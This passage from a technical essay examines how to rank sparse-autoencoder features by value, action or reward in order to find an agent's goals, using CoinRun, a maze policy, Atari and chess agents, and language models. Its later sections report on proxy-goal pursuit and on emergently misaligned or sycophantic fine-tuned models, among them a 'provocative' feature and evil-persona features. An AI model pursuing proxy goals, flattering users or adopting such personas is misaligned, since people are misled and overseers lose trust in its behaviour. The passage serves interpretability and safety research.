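removes the component along $v$ from any activation vector. They multiplied the weights of the following layer by $P$, which has the same effect as removing the direction at every position in every frame. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

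| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failure rates roughly unchanged. The edit for left-moving enemies was almost as specific. It also made failures at right-moving enemies more common, but enemies can change direction.

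So a ranking by value can find features that drive actions. The value head and the policy share layer 2b and everything after it except the final outputs, and both need information about where the buzzsaws are. But the behaviour that changed was hazard avoidance. Hilton and colleagues didn't blind the agent to coins, which would have tested a candidate goal feature more directly.

The last row of the table shows how much of the buzzsaw information the edit missed. Making buzzsaws invisible added about 32 percentage points of failures, and the edit added about 12, or 39% of that. Repeating the procedure to remove more directions produced at most about 50% blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. There was already a hint of this in the researchers' earlier factorisation of activations, where two of the 16 directions had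 "buzzsaw" in their labels. If a goal is spread out in the same way, the top-ranked feature may account for less than half of the goal's effect on behaviour, and a test that removes only this feature will underestimate the goal's strength.

### Why a coin can count as bad news

Most attributions had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but some didn't. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it.

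Hilton and colleagues' best guess is collinearity, meaning that some features nearly always appear together, so training can't settle how much weight each should have. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, and that a coin and a long wall always appear there together. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall. It could also add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. More generally, with $c$ and $w$ equal to 1 when the coin and wall are in view and 0 otherwise,

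$$V = V_0 + \alpha\, c + (2 - \alpha)\, w$$

gives the same estimate on every training level for any $\alpha$, where $V_0$ is the estimate without either object and both weights are in percentage points. The reward record says nothing about $\alpha$. Its value will depend on the network's starting weights and on accidents of training, apart from the few frames in which one object is in view slightly before the other.

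This makes the order of the two features unreliable. With $\alpha = 3$, the coin ranks well above the wall, and a ranking by signed attribution puts the wall among the hazards. With $\alpha = -1$, the two features swap positions. Both networks give the same value estimates until someone moves the coin. On a level with a coin and no wall, the estimate rises by 3% in one network and falls by 1% in the other.

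Ignoring the sign keeps the wall feature on the list in both networks, but it helps only a little because the effect sizes are still arbitrary. When two features in a value ranking are almost always active together, it is safer to treat them as one candidate until a test separates them.

### Value attribution when the coin moves

Koch and colleagues, whose agents ran past the coin, looked for that separation. They first put Hilton and colleagues' published agent into levels with the coin in a random place, and it ignored the coin just as their own agents had. This matters for ranking features by value because the coin had looked like an obvious candidate on ordinary levels, with its own direction and positive attribution, even though the agent wasn't pursuing coins.

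They then repeated the value attribution on the changed levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they factorised again, no direction seemed to detect coins in every context. The images that most activated several directions included coins, but together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Koch and colleagues called these results somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer result by following the value estimate through one whole episode, where it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than for the coin.

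Hilton replied that the analysis had used the changed levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The coin direction from ordinary levels might still have had some positive attribution on the changed levels, but too little to make the short list. He proposed keeping the directions from the ordinary levels and using the changed levels only to compute the attributions.

That test would separate explanations that the published analysis runs together. In simplified form, the attribution to the coin direction is its strength $c$ multiplied by the average slope $g$ of the value estimate along the path from the baseline. Suppose it is 4 points on ordinary levels, with $c = 1$ and $g = 4$. If it turned out to be 1 point on the changed levels, the cause could be either of these:

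- The direction is less active ($c = 0.25$, $g = 4$). The early layers then recognise coins mainly in their usual surroundings.
- The value head makes less use of it ($c = 1$, $g = 1$). The early layers then still recognise the coin, but it no longer counts as much towards the estimate.

Hilton expected a mixture of both. If the attribution turned out to be 4 points, other directions would simply have outranked the coin direction. The distinction matters because switching the feature on and off on the changed levels is a good test of whether the agent is pursuing coins only if the feature still detects them.

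No results of this test appear to have been published. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the same group's paper, uses a simpler method that maps the gradient of the value estimate onto the image's pixels. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so the researchers ignored the gradient's sign and looked only at its size. They concluded that the wall appears more important than the coin, though the coin may still matter somewhat. A pixel map can't distinguish between Hilton's two explanations, because the gradient passes through the early and late layers together.

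Hilton raised two further problems. His agent was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the changed levels came from a later version without the velocity marker, so the images were unfamiliar in more than the coin's position. He also warned against reading too much into the images that activate a direction most. A direction that puts only a small weight on coins can still have coins in most of its top images. One of his own directions had buzzsaws in all of its top images but was often active for platforms when no buzzsaw was visible.

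### Features that track the time remaining

A value estimate has to reflect how long the reward will take to arrive, so ranking by it favors features that have nothing to do with what the agent wants. For example, an agent might be sure to complete two CoinRun levels, one in 50 more steps and the other in 200. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a reward of 1, the correct values are about 0.95 and 0.82, even though the right action in both levels may be to run right. If the background happens to identify the level, a background feature can explain a difference of 0.13 in the value estimate, more than four times the jump that the imaginary coin produced.

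*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this argument with two levels of different lengths, one with a black background and one with a blue background. An accurate critic has to pick up on such details, although they are irrelevant to the best policy. In the paper's CoinRun example, the critic of an agent trained with PPO on 200 levels had learned to roughly track elapsed time, and its value estimates rose almost linearly with the number of steps taken.

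Hilton and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an agent on only 100 levels. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, and the directions behind it responded to irrelevant background objects. This agent completed nearly all of its training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Two researchers judged whether each direction in such agents was interpretable. On average across both researchers and two training runs, they judged 20% of the directions interpretable with 100 training levels and about 84% with 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers could partly guess how many levels an agent had seen and stopped once the trend looked clear.

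More varied training levels therefore make a value ranking more useful, but they don't remove the bias. The correct value depends on the time remaining however many levels there are, and at the end of a level the scenery is the most reliable sign of how much time is left.

Another option is to rank features by their effect on the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. A feature that raises the value of all actions equally doesn't change the advantage, so this ranking should bring up fewer features for time and scenery. It would also be closer to a ranking by action. *Decoupling Value and Policy* trained agents whose policy network also predicts the advantage, and this prediction didn't depend clearly on the step number.

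One strength of the value estimate in a search for proxy goals is that it can respond to something that never earned a reward itself. In Koch and colleagues' game of keys and chests, the agent went after keys it didn't need. Keys were scarce during training, so holding one was a good sign that a chest would soon open. A well-trained critic should therefore give a higher estimate when the agent holds a key, which would put a key feature near the top of a value ranking. This is a prediction based on how critics learn, and nobody appears to have checked it in this agent.

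### The critic's goal and the actor's goal

Even a perfect ranking by value describes the critic, which normally doesn't choose actions. In the agent that ran through the permeable wall, the critic had learned the wall as a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned a direction of travel as a proxy for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They think the two parts have different inductive biases, or tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others.

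*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that such differences are common. When the actor and critic had separate networks, they extracted different information about the environment across all the benchmarks and on-policy algorithms in the study. The actor did better with information that holds across levels than with details of particular levels. Shared layers have to hold both kinds of features, and ranking by the value estimate will tend to favour the level-specific ones.

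The critic still influences the actor during training. The same study found that a separate critic tends to bias the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's own learning easier, which affects what the agent explores. A feature with a large effect on the value estimate may therefore have helped shape the policy, even if the finished policy doesn't use it.

A feature for value can also affect actions. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plays Pong at expert level with only three active units in a layer shared by the policy and the value head. These units are single neurons, not dictionary features, but three are few enough to compare in full.

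| Unit | Correlation with value estimate | How well it separates the actions (Fisher ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.513 | 0.724 |
| 47 | 0.277 | 0.801 |
| 54 | 0.516 | 0.014 |

The Fisher ratio is high when a unit's activity differs clearly depending on whether the agent moves up, moves down or stays still. Ranking by one column gives the reverse of ranking by the other, although units 42 and 54 are almost tied on value. Removing unit 54 cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, even though it looks like a pure value unit.

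The paper attributes this to the policy and value head sharing their features, with unit 54 primarily supporting value estimation. That can't be the full explanation. If the value estimate plays no part in choosing moves, removing unit 54 can lower the score only by changing the action logits. More likely, the policy uses unit 54 in combination with the other two units. For example, high activity in unit 42 might make the agent move up when unit 54 is active and down when it isn't. Unit 54 alone would then be almost useless for predicting the next move, but the agent would play badly without it. This is one agent from one training run, but it shows why neither column can replace an ablation that measures the effect on the actions.

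### Language models without a critic

Many language models have no value estimate to rank by. PPO trains a value network alongside the language model, and the value network is usually as large as the language model. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), developers of recent reasoning and agentic models have mostly dropped the value network. They instead sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with a baseline computed from the group.

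Some future agents will probably still have critics, though. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO, the best-known critic-free method, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO often matched or beat it with larger ones. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. The paper concludes that neither method is better in general.

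Even then, a researcher can't simply reuse the CoinRun method, which relied on layers that the critic and the policy shared. If the critic is a separate network, the gradient of its value estimate doesn't reach the policy's features. A researcher could train a dictionary on the critic's own layers and rank those features by value, but the critic doesn't choose the words. Another option is to train a small linear value head on the language model's activations to predict the return. The ranking would then show which features help predict success, but the model itself might not use them for that purpose.

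A critic's features become more relevant when its estimate is used as the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematical reasoning, freezes it, calibrates its estimate and continues training the language model with that estimate as the only reward. The features that raise the estimate then show what training rewarded, including any errors in the estimate that the language model could learn to exploit, but they don't show what the model learned.

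### Dictionary features and action values

No published study appears to have ranked all the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by their effect on a game agent's value head. The closest work concerns agents that choose actions by estimated value. A *deep Q-network* has one output per action, called a Q-value, which estimates the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so there is no separate actor that could learn something else.

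DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained 24 deep Q networks on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, and a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features for each. About 70 to 85% of the features were dead, which left roughly 300 to 600 live features per network. DuPlessie chose a few live features by hand and showed how removing each one changed the preferred direction of movement. One feature was most active when the player was leaving the bottom-right corner after picking up a power-up there, and it discouraged moving down or right. This is consistent with pursuing points, since the player had already collected many of the points nearby, but it could just as well be a habit tied to that corner.

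The autoencoders describe the last hidden layer, so head alignment gives a feature's exact effect on every Q-value. Let $d$ be the feature's direction and $u_a$ the output weights for action $a$, one of nine. The alignment then splits into two parts:

$$u_a \cdot d \;=\; \underbrace{\bar u \cdot d}_{\text{same for every action}} \;+\; \underbrace{(u_a - \bar u)\cdot d}_{\text{differs between actions}}, \qquad \bar u = \tfrac19 \sum_a u_a$$

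The common part changes the return the network predicts, but only the remaining part can change which action it picks. A feature that lowers every Q-value by 5 would rank high by its effect on predicted return but have no effect on play. A feature that adds 1 for "up" and subtracts 1 for "down" has a common part of zero but can change the action.

A feature from DuPlessie's earlier *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* shows why the split matters. It was active in 2.39% of frames, those in which the player was losing its last life. At that point the game ignores the joystick and no more points are available. Learning this concept helps a Q-network in training, although DuPlessie thought it brought no benefit and found it interesting that the network had learned it. A Q-network learns by reducing its prediction errors, and the correct prediction here is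 that no more reward is coming. Such a feature should have a large common part. It also pushed the agent up and to the right, which had no consequences, so even the part that differs between actions can be misleading in states where actions don't matter.

Ranking all the live features of one of these networks by both parts would take only a few thousand dot products, but DuPlessie published neither ranking. The agents also weren't known to pursue a wrong goal, so even complete rankings wouldn't show whether the method can find one.

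Some dictionary features in stronger agents track predicted value. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, but they reproduce what a layer computes from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. One feature was active across the whole board in positions the network rated very good for the player to move, with a predicted value above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. This description fit 89.9% of the feature's activity, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of the cases that fit the description. The figures for a matching feature, active in very bad positions, were 83.1% and 77.7%. Both features represent the predicted outcome, so they are likely to do well in a value ranking, but they don't show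 what makes a position good or bad.

Lin and colleagues, however, scored features by how much each one changed the probability of a particular move, not by its effect on that value. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of agents that sort shapes into buckets according to rules, also ties its features to the policy. It trains the autoencoder to predict the agent's action logits as well as reconstruct its activations.

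## What does ranking by the chosen action bring up?

Scoring features by their effect on the agent's action leaves out those that only the value head uses. But the highest scores tend to go to features for the movement, such as "go right now", while features for what the agent is moving towards rank lower. In language models, high scores often go to features for a way of answering. The size of this bias depends on the layer the dictionary describes and on how the researcher turns an action into a number.

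### Four ways to score an action

Suppose an agent in a maze has logits of 2 for right, 1 for up and 0 for left and down, so it goes right with a probability of 61%. A researcher can measure a feature's effect on the logit for "right", on the logarithm of its probability, on the difference between the logits for right and up, or on the whole distribution. For the whole distribution, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

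$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi'(a)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the action probabilities without and with the feature. It is zero only if the two are identical. Here are the four scores for four imaginary features:

| What the feature adds | Logit for right | Log-probability of right | Right minus up | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to every logit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
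| 1 to right | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 to right and 1 to up | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 to left, −1 to down | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Ranking by the raw logit puts the first feature at the top, although that feature leaves every probability unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the raw logit somewhat unprincipled for this reason. It helps to subtract the average of all the logits first.

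Such shifts don't change the log-probability, but it saturates. Its derivative with respect to the chosen action's logit is $1 - \pi(a)$, which is 0.39 here and 0.01 when the action has a probability of 0.99. In states where the chosen action's probability is close to 1, even the features that made it so high get gradient scores close to zero.

When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. It is roughly linear in what each component adds, and it cancels anything that raises both logits. They warn that it can also rise when a change merely damages the network, if the damage weakens a strong preference for the wrong answer. The cancelling can also be a problem when searching for goals. The third feature in the table scores zero even though it pushes the agent towards the top right by either route, as a goal of reaching that corner might.

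The KL divergence does reflect the third feature's effect, but it ranks the fourth feature higher, even though the fourth mostly shifts probability between two moves the agent rarely makes. It also can't be estimated with a plain gradient. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero, and so is the linear estimate for every feature. A researcher who wants to rank features by KL divergence has to run the ablations or use second derivatives.

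The choice of score also matters in real networks. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the same parts of GPT-2 XL and scored the results by probability and by logit difference. The last word of the sentence's subject appeared more important when they used probability.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives chess examples of the cases in the first and last rows of the table. The paper scores pieces on the board, not features inside a network, by removing each piece and measuring how the estimated value of each move changes. In one position, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of all moves by about the same amount, so older methods marked it as important. Methods that compared the whole policy also marked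 a black pawn as important, because removing it makes a different move more attractive.

Their own score combines two numbers. $\Delta p$ is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen move, and $K = 1/(1 + D)$, where $D$ is the KL divergence among the remaining moves:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

The score is low if either number is low. Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with maps based on this score and 57% without any map. With maps from the two older methods, they solved 41% and 25%. So the score finds what explains one move, but it may be too narrow for finding goals, because a feature that favours both right and up changes the balance among the moves not taken, which lowers $K$. On Atari agents, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) found this score best at capturing what affects the choice of action, while two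 other methods were better suited to what affects the value of the state.

### Why movements outrank goals

Suppose three features in a middle layer each favour going right. The feature for cheese to the right adds 0.8 to the logit for "right" relative to the other moves, the one for the agent's tendency to head for the corner adds 0.7, and the one for an open corridor adds 0.5. All three act through one "go right" feature in the last layer, so ablating that feature lowers the relative logit by 2.0, more than twice the effect of any one of the three. The middle-layer features that favour going right vary from state to state, but the "go right" feature has a large effect whenever the agent goes right.

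In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar division between layers in Gemma 2, a family of language models. They took 100 random dictionary features from each layer and worked out which words each feature's direction would promote at the output. A feature's *input score* is high if the words that activate it are among those promoted words. Its *output score* is high if amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt makes a promoted word much more likely. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and features in between scored low on both. Output scores are higher in late layers partly by construction, since they only measure the effect on words the direction promotes directly. Both scores could easily miss a feature in the middle layers that affects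 behaviour through several later steps.

Movement features also appear near the middle of a network. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders there, on networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They sorted features into state concepts, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts, such as "arm going down next". In the policy OpenVLA, they held single movement features at a high value while the robot ran. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the arm then moved the named way in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. A ranking by action would probably put such features near the top. But they describe how the arm moves, and the same downward movement could be used to pick up a bowl or put it down.

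### Directions and cheese in one maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained a network that shows both kinds of feature. It controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the last convolutional layer, which feeds the two final layers that choose the action. Its author compared activations in two mazes that differed by a single wall, which made the path to the cheese go up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed most, with a total activity of 36.7 in the first maze and 1.4 in the second. The ten channels with the largest differences all got labels such as "up", "right" or "down or left". Ranking channels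 by how much their activity changes between states that require different actions is simpler than attribution, but it ranks the same kind of feature highly.

The author then looked at *decision squares*, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, and kept only cases in which channel 121 was highly active.

| Channel 121 highly active, 1,000 mazes each | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
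|---|---|---|
| Mouse most likely goes up | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| Cheese is up | 99.5% | 39.1% |

On the training distribution, the channel could be mistaken for a cheese detector. When the cheese was moved, the channel's link to the cheese mostly disappeared, but its link to the agent's movement remained. A matching channel for "right" behaved almost identically.

Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but not that it carries the goal of reaching the top-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach this cheese, so weakening any habit of going up would help it succeed.

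A direction channel can encode later moves as well as the next one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. High activity at a location in one of its channels means that the network will push a box there in that channel's direction, so the channels together store a plan. In the maze network, by contrast, channel 121 had high values only around the mouse's position.

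In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked at maps of all 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the maze network and found eleven whose activity followed the cheese. As a test, they replaced these channels' activations at decision squares with activations from another maze. The most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It still changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little other information.

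The researchers could redirect the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen position in channel 55, to a large positive value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze. On 13-by-13 mazes, a score for how likely the mouse was to go straight to the chosen square averaged 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

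Channel 55 comes much closer than channel 121 to the working definition of a goal feature, because the same edit leads to different moves depending on where the mouse is. But it might only represent where the cheese is, with later layers making the mouse go there. In that case, the edit would draw the mouse by making the network represent cheese where there is none. The channel also doesn't account for the proxy goal, which is the corner.

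Nobody appears to have ranked this network's channels by attribution to the action. The cheese channels would probably rank low, since they are redundant and their effect on the logit for "up" changes sign with the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues found them by eye, which is feasible for 128 channels but not for two million features.

A better target would be defined by the outcome instead of the move. At each decision square, it could be the logit of the move towards the cheese minus the logit of the move towards the corner. A cheese feature that always adds 0.3 to the logit of the move towards the cheese would average 0.3, whatever the direction. A "go up" feature that adds 1 to the logit for "up" would score $+1$ where the cheese is up and $-1$ where the corner is up, so its average would be zero if it were equally active in both cases. But the corner was up in 61% of the cases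 where channel 121 was highly active. If the channel added 1 to the logit for "up" in all of those cases, its average would be $0.39 - 0.61 = -0.22$, and it might look like a weak corner feature. The new target would therefore reduce the bias towards movements but not remove it.

Mini and colleagues measured behaviour in this way, though not to rank features. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made moves towards the cheese much less likely at decision squares in 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made moves towards the corner more likely, but subtracting it didn't make them less likely. A test that only removes activity could therefore have missed the corner vector's effect.

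### A dictionary trained to predict actions

The action can also influence which features exist in the first place. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* studies the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts shapes into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. One of two rules applies in each episode:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
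|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules disagree on every shape, so the agent can try one rule and switch if the game rejects its first move. The trained agent, a small transformer, does this. Its autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert \hat h - h \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\lVert z \rVert_1 \;+\; 0.1\,\lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2,$$

where the first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and activity penalty, with $h$ for the activation. The last term is the unusual one. It compares the agent's action logits $\ell$ with $G(z)$, the output of a linear map trained at the same time. An ordinary autoencoder can leave a direction in the error term if it accounts for little of the activation, even if the policy relies on it. The extra term encourages the dictionary to keep that direction.

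The extra term doesn't encourage every feature that matters to the action, because $G$ is linear. To help with all four shapes, a feature that is active whenever rule 1 applies would have to favour bucket 2 over 0 for squares, 0 over 1 for circles, 1 over 3 for stars and 3 over 2 for triangles. No fixed set of preferences can do this, because the four requirements form a cycle. A feature for "square into bucket 2" doesn't have this problem, so the extra term favours features for particular moves over a feature for the rule that explains them. The term also uses raw logits, so a feature that tracks their common level could reduce the loss without affecting any action.

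One feature in the paper was most active on opening moves that put a circle into bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square into bucket 2. On 10,000 held-out activations, the group of features that were at least 80% precise for a bucket covered every decision involving that bucket. The equivalent groups for shapes covered 79% of decisions. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time on average.

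The paper doesn't compare its dictionary with one trained without the extra term, so the term's effect is unknown. The researchers also didn't change any features to see whether the agent's moves would change. They matched features only to shapes, buckets and patterns of action, so it is still unclear whether any feature represents the goal of clearing the board.

### Whole answers as actions

For a language model, a researcher can treat a whole answer as the action. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this in the OpenAI study that ranked two million features by attribution. They started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of its answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. They then computed the difference between each feature's attributions to the two answers.

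Because the prompt is the same, so are the activations on its tokens. If $C$ is the bad answer and $C'$ the good one, the difference in attribution at token $t$ is therefore

$$\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\;\; d_i\cdot\nabla_{a_t}\big[\log P(C) - \log P(C')\big],$$

with $\bar a$ again the average activation. This is the logit difference, with answers in place of moves. A feature that makes both answers more probable to the same degree, perhaps because it represents the topic, cancels out. The researchers averaged over tokens and pairs, and kept the 100 features with the largest scores.

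Many of these features promoted words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" or "hypocrisy". As a separate check, the researchers steered with each feature by adding or subtracting its direction while the model wrote new answers. They tried to suppress misalignment in the misaligned model and to produce it in a separate, aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more features that could steer the models, and its average effect was larger.

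The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, the attribution list again did better on both counts. Guo and colleagues provide independent support from four combinations of language model and dictionary. On prompts not used for selection, ablating sets of features chosen by attribution had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation or similar statistics.

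The evidence is mixed on how much causal selection helps steering. Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores and raised steering scores on a standard benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) dropped the output score from a similar procedure and saw little change, which it described as surprising. One possible reason is that the procedure already required a minimum amount of data to support each feature's label, which had removed many poor candidates.

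### The "provocative" feature

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's cases. It also had the strongest effect when used to steer an aligned model, increasing misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. The feature promotes words such as "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". It activates most on long-form political argument from the web, and steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary answers, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

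The two descriptions, political argument and incendiary answers, differ enough that this is a reason not to rely on either alone. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports from experiments on three language models that a label based on the text that most activates a feature can misdescribe the effect of steering with it.

The evidence fits a style feature better than a goal feature. A goal feature should favour an outcome even when reaching it takes a calm, polite answer, and no published result shows that this feature does. Its effect on misalignment could come partly from tone, since violent rhetoric is likely to get a bad grade whatever the model is trying to achieve. But "style" may be too narrow a description, because the same feature increased two rather different failures. It could be moving the model away from its usual way of answering, which would make many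 kinds of bad answer more likely.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a feature that, when strengthened, brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. The feature is most active on instructional, explanatory writing in web texts and on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in chats. However, many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. The study therefore distinguishes active drivers of misalignment from protective features, since a feature that can stop a behaviour need not be involved in causing it.

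One way to separate style from choice is to have the model answer with a single letter, which leaves no room for style. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) did this with 32 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as returning a lost wallet or keeping the cash. It scored features by how far steering shifted the probability of the misaligned letter. It then used this score, automatic descriptions and the researchers' own reading to choose from the 200 features that had shifted most in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen models. The chosen features included ones for an evil persona, fictional villains, sarcasm and doing the opposite of what is normal. Removing ten such features from one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. A feature that changes the letter affects more than tone, but it may still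 represent a character the model is playing rather than an outcome it pursues. Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't report a test of this kind for the provocative feature.

### What matched pairs leave out

Cancelling shared causes makes the attribution list easier to read, but it can also hide a goal that is one of those causes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of comparing a sentence about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the parts of a model that distinguish the two people but misses those that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, if a model had the goal of winning a user's trust, that goal might make both a flattering answer and an honest one more probable. The feature behind it would cancel, and the list would show only the features that favoured the flattering answer over the honest one.

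The method also requires someone to know which behaviour is bad and to have examples of both good and bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing could sample good and bad answers to the same prompt because their models behaved inconsistently. On the ordinary levels of CoinRun, the same moves serve both the intended goal and the proxy goal, so there are no good and bad actions to pair unless a researcher first thinks of moving the coin.

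## What does ranking by received reward bring up?

Ranking by received reward brings up features that tend to be active when things are going well. These include features of the moment of success, the surrounding scenery and, in language models, the topic. The score is computed only from each feature's activity and the rewards the environment gave. It doesn't measure any effect on the network's outputs, so a feature can rank first even if neither the value head nor the policy uses it.

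### Four targets for one correlation

The basic score is the correlation between a feature's strength $f_i$ and some measure of reward $y$ over many recorded steps:

$$\mathrm{corr}(f_i, y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f_i, y)}{\sigma(f_i)\,\sigma(y)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For $y$, a researcher can use the immediate reward $r_t$, the return $G_t$, the advantage, or the *temporal-difference error*

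$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This error is how much better one step turned out than the value estimate implied. If the critic is accurate, the error's average for a given action in a given state is that action's advantage.

Suppose a CoinRun agent always finishes its levels in 100 steps, with a reward of 1 on the last step and a discount factor of 0.999. Four imaginary features are either on or off:

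| Feature is on | Correlation with immediate reward | Correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| On the last step, as the agent touches the coin | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| For the last 10 steps, with the coin in view | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| For the last 10 steps, with the end wall in view | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| For the last 50 steps, because of the background | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Ranking by immediate reward favours the feature for touching the coin, which switches on too late to guide the agent to it. Ranking by return reverses the order and puts the background first. The agent always succeeds, so the return varies only with the time remaining, from about 0.91 to 1. This small range doesn't lower the scores, because a correlation divides by the standard deviation of its target.

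Hilton and colleagues' agent failed about one level in 200. If failed levels last as long as the others, they account for about 86% of the variance in return. A ranking by received reward then depends mostly on which features were active in the failed levels, such as those for buzzsaws. The ranking also needs a lot of data, because 10,000 levels contain only about 50 failures.

The temporal-difference error removes rewards that the critic saw coming. In the example, an accurate critic makes the error zero on every step, even the last, so there is nothing to correlate with. If outcomes do vary, an accurate critic's errors still average zero in each state. For a feature whose strength depends only on the current state, this gives

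$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f(s_t), \delta_t\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s_t)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t \mid s_t]\big] - \mathbb{E}[f(s_t)]\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] = 0.$$

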